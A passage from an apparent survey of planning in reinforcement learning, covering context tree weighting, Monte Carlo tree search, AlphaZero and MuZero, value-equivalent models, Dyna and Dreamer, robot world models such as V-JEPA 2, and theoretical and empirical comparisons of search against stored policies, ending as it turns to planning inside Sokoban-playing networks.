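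The probabilities come from counting. If a zeros and b ones have followed a context so far, the tree predicts a 1 with probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1). After one zero and three ones, this is 3.5/5 = 0.7.

As in AIXI, simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Each additional bit in a tree's description halves its weight. If the maximum depth is 3, the tree that ignores the history has a one-bit description and a weight of 1/2. The tree in the example above has a five-bit description and a weight of 1/32.

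There are 26 trees with a depth of at most 3 and 458,330 with a depth of at most 5, and Veness and colleagues used maximum depths between 32 and 96. Context tree weighting averages over all these trees exactly without listing them. It keeps one large tree, and at each branching point it combines, with equal prior weight, the possibility that earlier bits affect the prediction and the possibility that they don't. The computation for each new bit therefore grows only in proportion to the maximum depth. But the agent will predict badly if the important information lies further back than that depth, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

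### Tree search in four steps

Monte Carlo tree search decides which futures to sample by keeping a tree of the situations it has examined. The tree starts with only the present situation, and the search repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the present, it follows the tree downwards. It picks actions with the formula below and draws each percept from the model's probabilities, until it reaches a situation it has not examined.
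2. **Expansion.** It adds this situation to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It continues from there with random actions up to the horizon, while the model supplies the percepts.
4. **Backpropagation.** It adds up the rewards and uses the total to update the average for every action and situation on the path.

The selection formula gives each action a score:

score = average total reward + C × √(ln T / Tₐ)

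The average is on a scale from 0 to 1. T is the number of simulations that have passed through the current situation, and Tₐ is the number that took action a there. The first term favours actions that have had good results, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. C sets the balance between them.

Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a junction in a maze. Eighty went left and earned an average reward of 0.60, and twenty went right and earned an average of 0.50. If C is 1, left scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and right scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the next simulation goes right. If that simulation earns 0.92, the average for right rises to 0.52. If the average for right stayed at 0.50, the search would send 21 simulations right before returning to left.

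When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. With enough simulations, the averages approach the values that an exhaustive search with the same model and horizon would give.

### Nine small games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine games without telling it the rules. In one, Tiger, gold lies behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the wrong one gives a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85 percent of the time. After listening once, the agent should expect to lose 6.5 by opening the door that seems safe. If it listens twice and gets the same result, it is about 97 percent sure and can expect to gain 6.7, so it needs to plan more than one step ahead.

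The agent did at least as well as two competing programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game on which Veness and colleagues compared them. In eight games it came close to the best possible play with these resources:

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze in one dimension | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
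| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

In Extended Tiger, the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while sitting, and must stand up before it opens a door. Tree search averaged a reward of 3.97 per step, while a simpler planner that tried each first action and then continued at random averaged −0.97. In most of the other games, the two planners did about equally well. Veness and colleagues attributed this to their choice of games, in which an accurate model mattered more than long plans.

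The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score improved with both more experience and more simulations.

Unlike AIXI, the agent needed a separate rule for exploring, because it looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead. In the earlier example with two levers, an agent that looked three steps ahead would never test the unknown lever. Veness and colleagues therefore made their agent sometimes act at random while it was learning.

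### AlphaZero learns from its own search

Random continuations are a poor guide to a chess position because random players soon lose a winning advantage. In the cheese maze, Veness and colleagues trained a predictor on the actions that the search chose and used it in place of random actions, and the search then did better. David Silver, a co-author, later led work at DeepMind on a program that relies on a similar idea throughout.

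AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), uses a neural network to evaluate board positions. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and a value from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). When its search reaches a new position, AlphaZero uses the network's value instead of playing random moves to the end of the game.

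The move probabilities guide the selection step. DeepMind's formula for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, is approximately:

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the move so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is the probability that the network gives it. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and n is the number that chose this move. After 100 simulations, an untried move with a P of 0.05 gets a bonus of 0.63, which is probably enough for the search to try it soon. An untried move with a P of 0.001 gets only 0.013, and the search won't try it unless every other move scores very low.

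AlphaZero improves by playing against itself. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the search then tries them 200, 560 and 40 times. The search has shifted the preference to 25, 70 and 5 percent. Training adjusts the network's probabilities towards these new figures, and its values towards the results of the finished games. In symbols, training reduces this quantity:

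(z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game, v is the predicted value, π is the share of simulations that chose each move, and p is the network's probability for that move. A further term discourages large network weights. This is distillation in a loop, because the improved network guides the next search, which produces better training examples.

AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, it won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, and won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The programs ran on different hardware, so the match doesn't compare them with equal computing power, but it shows that a selective search can beat one that examines almost 900 times as many positions. Newell and Simon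 had made the same observation about grandmasters.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well, so only AlphaZero's method of learning is general.

### MuZero plans without the rules

AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator, which the rules of a board game provide. Most problems don't come with one. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with a model that the program learns. MuZero has three parts:

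- The representation function turns past observations, such as recent video frames, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and a value.

MuZero applies the dynamics function three times to look three moves ahead, without ever producing a picture of the future board or screen. Training follows real sequences of play for five steps at a time and adjusts all three functions together, so that the predicted rewards match the actual rewards, the action probabilities match the results of the search, and the values match the later outcomes. Training does not require the hidden state to resemble the true state of the game, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct it.

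MuZero's simulations can therefore depart from the rules. The program receives a list of legal moves only for the current position, so its search can consider illegal moves at later steps. The network learns to give these moves low probabilities because they never occur in real play. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

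MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari video games, where 100 percent is the level of human testers, its median score was 2,041 percent. The best previous program, R2D2, learned without a model and had a median score of 1,921 percent. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games, with about half as much experience.

### A useful model need not reproduce the world

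Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explained why a model like MuZero's can be good enough. Planning with values uses one calculation over and over. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a value, the calculation is:

new value of s = expected [reward + γ × v(next state)]

The expectation is over the actions that π might take in state s and the states that might follow, and γ is the discount factor. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if the formula gives the same result in both for every policy and function in the set. A planner that uses only these policies and functions gets the same results from the model as from the real environment.

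Suppose a faulty lift goes to floor 1 half the time and floor 3 the other half, while a robot's model predicts that it always goes to floor 2. The model is wrong about every ride, but if the floors are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the robot, the expected value of a ride is 2 both in reality and in the model, so the error makes no difference.

If the robot then has to deliver a parcel to floor 3, only reaching that floor has value. The real lift gets there half the time, but the model predicts that it never will. To be right about both tasks, a model must have the true probabilities.

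Grimm and colleagues proved that this holds in general. As the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models are value equivalent, until only the true one remains. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, like the one Richens and colleagues used to test their procedure, 1,900 transition probabilities can vary independently. Five sufficiently different policies and ten independent value functions leave at most 1,000 degrees of freedom, and twenty value functions leave none. This agrees with Richens and colleagues' result that an agent with many goals needs an accurate model, and with the finding that AIQI, which predicts a single reward, can do without one.

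Leaving things out can also make a model better. In the earlier example of a camera that shows a busy street and a small lamp, only the lamp affects the reward. If a small network learns to predict the whole picture as accurately as possible, it may use its capacity on the traffic and get the lamp wrong. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model that best fits the observed transitions may fail to be value equivalent even when an equally simple model would succeed. However, MuZero's model may be useless for a new goal that depends on something that didn't matter for the goal it was trained on.

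### Planning before the moment of choice

AlphaZero and MuZero search whenever they have to act, but other programs use background planning. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, is an early example. After each real step, it uses a learning rule to update its stored values, updates its model, and then applies the same rule to several steps that it simulates with the model.

The driver with two routes to work needed four 50-minute queues to change her habit. With Dyna's method, one queue would be enough. The real queue lowers the bridge's value from −20 to −23. If she imagines three more that evening, the value falls to −25.7, then −28.1, then −30.3. That is just below the ring road's −30, so the next morning she takes the ring road without thinking about it.

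The Dreamer series of programs, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, does this with neural networks. A world model learns from recorded experience to predict how a compressed description of the scene will change. A policy then practises inside the model, trying actions in imagined futures and learning from the predicted rewards. When Dreamer acts in the real environment, the trained policy chooses each action directly, without searching through possible futures. Dreamer is therefore a practical counterexample to the search claim. It is also an example of the usefulness claim, because the world model was essential to its training.

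Both kinds of planning have drawbacks. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), decision-time planning adapts immediately to a new goal and can use extra computing time, but the model's errors can affect it again at every step. A stored policy acts quickly but may need retraining when the goal changes. For example, the driver's habit of going to her office doesn't help when she has to go to the hospital.

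### Remembering instead of imagining

Many model-free programs store their past experience and learn from it repeatedly, which is called replay. If the driver spent the evening remembering the real queue three times instead of imagining three new ones, the bridge's value would still fall to −30.3. The calculation would be the same, but it would count as learning from memory rather than planning with a model.

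One could call the memory a model, since it returns what happened after a given action in a given situation. But it returns nothing for an action the agent has never tried there, while a learned model can at least produce an estimate. In *When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Hado van Hasselt, Matteo Hessel and John Aslanides argued that replay should do as well as a learned model, or better, if the model only generates extra steps from situations the agent has already seen. Schrittwieser and colleagues cite their paper as evidence that earlier model-based programs lagged behind well-tuned model-free ones on Atari, even in how much they learned from the same amount of data.

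A version of MuZero called Reanalyze combines memory with simulation. It searches again from positions in stored games, using its latest network to simulate alternatives it hadn't tried. This gives better training examples without any new play. With 200 million frames of experience per game, Reanalyze reached a median Atari score of 731 percent, compared with 431 percent for the best model-free program with the same amount.

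### When simulated steps go wrong

Each step of a simulation starts from the result of the last, so errors accumulate. If each step is right with probability 0.95, and errors are independent, a 20-step simulation is entirely right with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. At 0.99 per step, this rises to 82 percent. Real models can do worse, because one mistake may lead to a situation unlike anything in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. But a simulation with mistakes in it can still lead to the right choice, because many mistakes don't affect which action looks best.

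Search also makes the problem worse because comparing more plans raises the chance that the model badly overrates at least one. Suppose that 20 plans are equally good, and that the model has a 5 percent chance of badly overrating each one. The chance that it overrates at least one is 64 percent. If it does, the search will choose a plan because of that error.

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. If each step has a 0.95 chance of being correct, all five steps of a five-step rollout are correct 77 percent of the time. MBPO, a background planning method described in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), trains its policy on short rollouts. Each rollout starts from a situation that really occurred, so the simulation never goes far from real data.

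A short rollout ignores everything that happens afterwards, unless the program adds a learned value at the end. After L simulated steps, MuZero estimates the total reward as:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(L−1) r_L + γ^L v

The value v covers the rest of the future in a single prediction, so the program avoids simulating a long chain of steps, but the estimate is only as accurate as v. TD-MPC2 similarly combines planning in a compressed description with learned values. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) lists it among recent successors of Dyna.

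Replanning also helps. The agent plans several steps, takes only the first, observes the result and plans again. Errors in the later steps then can't accumulate as the agent acts, although they may already have led it to choose a bad first action. Replanning takes a lot of computation, because each action requires a new search.

These remedies don't remove the need for a good model. In Go, MuZero kept improving when it had 100 times longer to search than in training, and throughout it matched the performance of AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect simulator. On Atari, its gains from more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute to its model being less accurate than in Go.

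### Recent results in Minecraft and robotics

Dreamer 4, the latest program in its series, learned to play Minecraft from recordings, without interacting with the game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way. Finding a diamond takes a long chain of steps, from collecting wood to making an iron pickaxe. Dreamer 4 substantially outperformed OpenAI's VPT agent while using 100 times less data. It also did better than policies that only imitated the recorded players, so practising in imagination helped. Like its predecessors, it acts from its trained policy and doesn't search.

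V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, searches through possible actions. Meta first trained a network on over a million hours of internet video to predict a compressed description of the missing parts of a scene. It then trained a second network on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how an action changes the compressed description. To have the robot move an object, a person gives it a picture of the desired result. The robot predicts the results of many sequences of actions and compares how closely each matches the picture.

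*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests of a planning program on robot arms in two laboratories, without any training on those robots. Averaged over seven kinds of test, the planner succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for Octo, a robot policy that acts without planning. Both succeeded every time on the easiest test, and the planner's worst result was 25 percent. The programs differ in more than planning, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of planning alone. To pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, the robot needed pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the goal. By supplying these pictures, people had already divided the long task into short ones, and the robot spent four steps on the first, ten on the second and four on the last.

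The compressed description makes this search practical. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports planning times of about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates pictures of the future. Planning the 18 steps above would take about 5 minutes instead of 72. Sixteen seconds per action is still far too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

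*RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps V-JEPA's video network unchanged and trains the part that predicts the effects of actions on much more robot data. It also searches when it acts, scoring sequences of actions against a goal picture, taking the first action of the best one, and then planning again. The V-JEPA 2 team suggests training a policy in the model's imagined futures, as Dreamer does, and starting the search from the policy's proposals.

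## When does looking ahead beat a stored policy?

Most of the programs in the last section combine search with stored policies or values. Search takes time at every decision, while a stored policy takes memory and training in advance. For a task of limited length, a stored policy alone is enough in principle. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with a hypothetical machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply.

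### A table that can hold a conversation

Block's machine has to pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Since people can type only so much in an hour, the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with the listed conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

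Block concluded that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He compared it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He thought that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. The table simulates nothing, but Block did not think that simulation would be enough to make a machine intelligent. He imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would type. He thought that this machine would not be intelligent either, though he allowed that the case needed more discussion.

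The table would be impossibly large. Block started from an estimate that English has 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour has room for about 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. A more economical version stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's sentences then multiply the entries, but each exchange still makes the table 10^15 times larger:

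| Exchanges | Replies to store for the last exchange |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 |
| 2 | 10^30 |
| 10 | 10^150 |
| 50 | 10^750 |

Block answered that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He also considered a definition, suggested by Newell and Simon's work, that counts a system as intelligent only if it avoids this kind of exponential growth. He objected that human minds may just postpone the growth long enough to get by, in which case they would not count as intelligent either.

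An exhaustive search also grows exponentially, but in time instead of memory. The planner has an advantage because only one conversation will take place, so it can ignore most of the others. But a stored policy can be a rule instead of a table. A table of sums for every pair of eight-digit numbers would need about 10^16 entries, while the rule for adding them column by column fits on a page. In practice, whether looking ahead beats a stored policy depends on whether a good policy has a compact form that an agent can learn.

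### Simple rules with a complicated policy

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment with very simple rules and a very complicated best policy. Its state is a number s between 0 and 1, and the agent has two actions:

action 0: new s = 2s mod 1

action 1: new s = (2s + 2^(−H)) mod 1

"Mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever s is at least ½, minus a small penalty if it takes action 1. H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter.

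The rules are easier to follow with s written in binary. Doubling s moves every digit one place to the left, and the reward depends on the first digit. Action 1 also adds 1 at the Hth digit. If H is 4 and s is 0.10110, doubling gives 0.0110, and action 1 turns this into 0.0111. Three steps later, the new 1 reaches the first place and brings a reward. The best policy is to take action 1 exactly when digit H + 1 is 0.

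As s goes from 0 to 1, this policy has 2^(H+1) pieces. That is 32 pieces for H = 4, 2,048 for H = 10 and about 2.1 million for H = 20, while the rule for each action never has more than three. The networks in question compute functions made of straight-line pieces, and a network with one hidden layer of d units can produce at most d + 1 of them. Dong and colleagues proved that any such policy that earns at least 92 percent of the best possible reward needs exponentially more pieces as H grows. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore needs exponentially more width to represent one.

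Looking ahead reduces what the agent has to store. If it plans k steps and then uses a stored value, each extra step halves the number of pieces in the stored function. But a planner that tries every sequence of actions takes twice as long for each extra step. For H = 10:

| Steps of look-ahead | Pieces in the stored function | Sequences to try after each first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 1 |
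| 3 | 256 | 8 |
| 6 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |

Background planning doesn't have this advantage, because the agent still acts from a stored policy. Dong and colleagues compared both kinds of planning in an environment they generated partly at random. MBPO, which uses its model only for training, fell short of the best reward. So did the model-free program DQN, even with 16,384 hidden units and a million rounds of experience. Adding three steps of look-ahead to DQN made it nearly optimal. The best policy in this environment had only 765 pieces, so a network with 16,384 units could have represented it. DQN may therefore have failed partly because the policy was hard to find by training.

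Such environments are not rare among simple random ones. Of 1,000 fully random environments with a horizon of 10 and rules of at most four pieces, 8.6 percent had best policies with more than 100 pieces. When Dong and colleagues designed the rules to fluctuate more, 68.7 percent of environments had best policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

Even so, the policy is complicated only for a certain kind of network. A few lines of ordinary code can double s H times and check whether the result is below ½. A network with about H layers could also do the calculation step by step, though Dong and colleagues found such networks hard to train. They also searched realistic environments, including simulated tasks with robot arms and hands, for one whose best policy a large network couldn't represent, and found none. Planning helped agents learn these tasks from less experience, but it brought no further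 gain once a model-free program had trained long enough.

### Rules, policies and values in terms of circuits

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) uses a more general measure of complexity, the size of a circuit of logic gates. AC⁰ is the class of functions that such circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input.

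In the paper's first example, an agent faces a row of lamps. Each action flips two lamps, and the agent earns a reward when all of them are off. The rules and the reward are in AC⁰. But the agent can reach the reward only if the number of lit lamps is even, and no circuit in AC⁰ can tell odd from even for rows of every length. The optimal Q-function, which gives the best total reward after each action, is therefore outside AC⁰. With 20 lamps, a two-layer circuit needs more than half a million gates to tell odd from even, while a deeper circuit can do it in 19 small steps by processing the lamps in order.

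The best policy in this example is simple, though. The agent should switch off any two lit lamps, and if only one is lit, nothing it does will help. Zhu and colleagues proved their theorems for values, not policies. They extended the result to a broad class of environments in which the agent goes through a row of switches in a fixed order and can flip each one, sometimes only under certain conditions. Without such conditions, the best policy is again simple, because the agent only has to flip the switches in the wrong position. The exact value is harder because it depends on the number of those switches.

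Feng and Zhong (2023) pointed out a further limitation in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*. The value functions of Zhu and colleagues' broader class are in TC⁰, a larger complexity class that adds a gate for deciding whether most of its inputs are true. Neural networks with a fixed number of layers can compute these functions.

Feng and Zhong therefore constructed an environment in which the best policy itself is hard to compute. The agent sees a logical formula and can give up at once for a reward of 0.5. Otherwise it sets the variables to true or false one at a time, and earns 1 if the finished formula is true. The rules are in AC⁰. To make the best first move, the agent has to know whether any setting of the variables would make the formula true. This problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every case in polynomial time. If TC⁰ and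 NP are different classes, as most researchers believe, no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can represent the best policy.

In another environment, the agent works out the gates of a given circuit one by one and earns a reward if the final output is 1. Knowing what to do next is easy, but the value depends on the whole circuit's output. Computing that output is P-complete, so most researchers doubt that it can be done quickly by working on many parts at once, as a neural network does.

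| Environment | Rules | Best policy | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits (Dong and colleagues) | At most 3 pieces per action | 2^(H+1) pieces | Infinitely detailed |
| Lamps (Zhu and colleagues) | In AC⁰ | Easy in this example | Outside AC⁰ |
| Logical formula (Feng and Zhong) | In AC⁰ | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Circuit (Feng and Zhong) | In AC⁰ | In AC⁰ | P-complete |

These results compare how much an agent has to store, not how much it has to compute. A planner that knows the rules of the formula game still has to solve the formula, and with 50 variables, exhaustive search may have to try about 1.1 quadrillion settings. A policy can also take less storage than a model, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, when the world contains complicated details that don't affect the reward, like the traffic in the earlier example of the street camera and the lamp.

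Experiments with simulated robots matched the order in the theorems. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The networks approximated the rules and the reward much more accurately than they approximated the optimal Q-function. Feng and Zhong found the same on four tasks, with the error for the policy falling in between. But both studies measured errors over a single step, not over a long simulation.

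### Chess without search

Nobody knows the best policy for chess, but chess engines can approximate it by searching ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of an engine's skill a network could store. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish took 50 milliseconds for each of 15.3 billion moves, or about 24 years of computation in total. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters.

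The program gives the network the position and each legal move in turn, then plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It doesn't generate the positions that would follow. Against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. It also found the complete solution to 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network wasn't simply looking up stored answers, which is how Block's machine works.

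The network was weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, so Stockfish would be expected to score about 91 percent of the points against it. Enlarging the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters had added 234 rating points, but doubling that size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues were unsure whether an even larger network would close the gap.

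The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero, each with and without search. This is a better test of search during play, because the network stays the same:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

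Search added 478 rating points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, even compared with the stronger of each program's two networks. How a program divides its time also matters. Stockfish's rating rose from 2711 to 2935 when it could divide about the same total time freely among the moves, probably because it spent more time on the promising ones.

Some of the transformer's weaknesses arise because its input is only the current position. It can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw, so Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetition. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves lead to a certain win, their estimated winning chances are nearly the same, and the program may start one winning plan and then switch to another. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them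 had a winning chance above 99 percent. The program rated 2895 therefore used search to finish some of its games.

Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. One possible reason is that people often resign lost games, while programs play on and give it more chances to make mistakes. Programs may also be better at exploiting its occasional tactical mistakes, and ratings against people and against programs may not be comparable.

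Like other distilled policies, the transformer is strong evidence against the search claim. But it doesn't show that an agent can become good at chess without any search, because a chess engine that uses search produced all of its training labels. Ruoss and colleagues thought a network trained this way was unlikely to do much better than the engine that supplied the labels. They also reported that a concurrent project by the Leela team had produced networks of similar size that played better without search and used less computation. But Leela's project follows AlphaZero's method, which also trains networks on the results of search.

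### Exchanging training for search

Hex is a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained versions of AlphaZero to play it and found a simple relationship between computation in training and computation during play, in which a program with less training can make up for it by searching more. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports that in one set of these experiments, the programs always searched 64 positions per move in training and different numbers in play, so the differences in strength came only from search during play.

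Jones had expected computation during play to be much "cheaper" than computation in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones reasoned that a search has to improve only one decision, while training must improve decisions across all the positions that might come up. Block's table has the same disadvantage as training, in an extreme form, because it needs a reply for every possible conversation although only one will take place.

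Jones also suggested that each program in effect has a pool of strategies proportional in size to its computation, and that the program that picks the better strategy wins. If one program has 20 strategies and the other has 10, and each of the 30 is equally likely to be the best, the first program wins two games out of three. Jones cautioned that the smooth relationship between computation and strength might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) later found regular relationships between training computation and strength in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

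That study calculates training compute from the number of training steps, the new positions for each step, the simulations per move and the compute needed to run the network. It leaves out the compute for adjusting the network, which is much smaller than the compute for generating the games. Most of the compute in training is therefore used for search, so more training means more search in advance, in positions that may never come up again.

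### What planning contributes to MuZero

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick et al., 2020) tests what each part of MuZero's search contributes by removing or changing it. In most of the environments tested, search was most useful during learning, when it provided better actions to train the policy on and led the agent to more informative experience. Simple, shallow planning often did as well as deeper, more complicated planning.

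Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search would help a trained agent in situations it hadn't practised. It helped only slightly, and only when the model was highly accurate. This is surprising, because coping with new situations is the usual reason for giving an agent a model. They suggested that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning. If so, the results are weak evidence about harder tasks. Chess and Go do require such reasoning, and programs with accurate models play both much better when they search during a game.

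If a model is useful mainly for learning, an agent might get much of the benefit without simulating anything. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with a program named MR.Q. Model-based programs learn from more than rewards, because they also have to predict what happens next. MR.Q trains on similar predictions to learn a description of each situation from which it can estimate values with little more than a weighted sum. It acts on these values without planning or simulated experience.

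MR.Q used the same settings throughout and was competitive with both specialised and general-purpose programs on several common sets of tests. It had fewer parameters than general-purpose model-based programs and was much faster to train and run. By 2025, then, a model-free program could rival model-based ones across varied tasks. This suggests that those tasks don't require simulation, but it doesn't count against the model claim, because MR.Q learns part of what a model would contain. Being competitive doesn't mean being better everywhere, so planning may still be worth the extra computation in some tasks.

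Work on language models has made the distinction between a policy and a planner less clear. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz and colleagues (2024) trained a language model that reliably tracks the board and makes legal moves. In external planning, a separate search program uses the model. In internal planning, the model itself writes out possible continuations before choosing a move. The same network can therefore serve as a stored policy when time is short, or as part of a search when there is more time.

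### Which tasks favour search?

A stored policy is worth building when the same kind of decision comes up many times. Labeling the chess transformer's training data with Stockfish took about 765 million seconds. At 1.5 seconds per move, Stockfish could have searched for about 510 million moves in that time, or roughly 13 million games of 40 moves each. Search is the better choice for a single game, but a website with millions of players might be better served by the network. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to train and run the network, which would raise the number of games needed before the network requires less than search.

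When the goal changes, search has an advantage over a stored policy, but only if the rest of the planner still works. Suppose two chess players agree that whoever gets checkmated wins. The transformer's 15.3 billion labels are useless in this game, because they are based on both players trying to avoid checkmate. A search program can adopt the new goal straight away, since the rules for moving the pieces haven't changed. Near the end of the game, it will find good moves by following each line to its conclusion. Earlier on, it has to estimate the value of unfinished positions, and its old estimates are as useless as the transformer's labels. This may be one reason search helps less in new situations than one might expect.

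Long chains of consequences make a good policy harder to store, but they also make it harder to plan with an imperfect model. In Dong and colleagues' environment, every step doubles any error in s. If a learned model adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction at each step, its prediction is off by 0.007 after three steps and by 0.511 after nine, which is more than half the range. Using a stored policy also requires knowing the present state very precisely, but it doesn't add errors by predicting later states. Long chains therefore favour search most clearly when the rules are exact, as in board games.

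Search also takes time, which an agent can save by searching only when it needs to. If its stored values clearly favour one action in a familiar situation, looking ahead will rarely change its choice. Looking ahead is more useful when two actions seem almost equally good, or when the agent meets something its experience doesn't cover, such as the lane closure on the driver's way to work.

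## Do networks trained without a planner learn to plan?

A network that acts without a search program around it may still search internally. The chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues passes each position through many layers before it gives an estimate, and some of those layers could be comparing lines of play. If they are, the network is weaker evidence against the search claim than it seems. Researchers have looked for planning inside networks trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and networks trained on chess.

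### What would count as planning?

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) judged planning by behaviour alone. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data, and do better when it has more time to compute. They saw no clear reason not to call a network a planner if it imitates one almost perfectly, whatever happens inside it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, replied that complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. On their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result guide what it does. Evidence of planning would include internal activity from which researchers can read future actions or states, and signs that the network drops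 or improves bad plans. If researchers alter the plan, the network should also act on the altered version. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives a similar checklist but also requires the network to represent consequences several steps ahead, because every policy has to represent its next action, whether or not it plans.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. Under these definitions, a network can have a plan without searching.

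### A network that learned to push boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes in an area of eight by eight squares.

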